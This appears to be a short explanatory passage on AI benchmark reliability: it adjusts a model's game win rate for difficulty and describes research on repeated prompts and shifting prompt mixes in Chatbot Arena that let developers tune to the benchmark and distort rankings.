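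The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so a model could score higher on it and still be hurt by unfamiliarity with the game. Human win rates allow a rough correction. The best players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, which multiplies their odds of winning by about 3.4. Multiplying GPT-6 Astra's odds by the same factor would raise its win rate from 17% to about 41%. It won 35% of games in the sequel, so familiarity with the original may have helped it a little. Measuring a 35% win rate with a standard error of 5 points would take about 90 games, and the human figures are only estimates. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that the model's skill consisted mainly of remembered advice about the original.

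Many of the prompts that Chatbot Arena receives each day repeat earlier ones, which makes it easier to tune a model to the benchmark. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations that Cohere's models had received over several months and found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the monthly totals by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company that had the December prompts already had some of the January test.

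When a test changes, old and new scores also become harder to compare. Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and models that had left the leaderboard by then kept scores based on an earlier mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated such a shift with four models and two kinds of task, moving gradually from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking of the four changed, although nobody had tuned anything.
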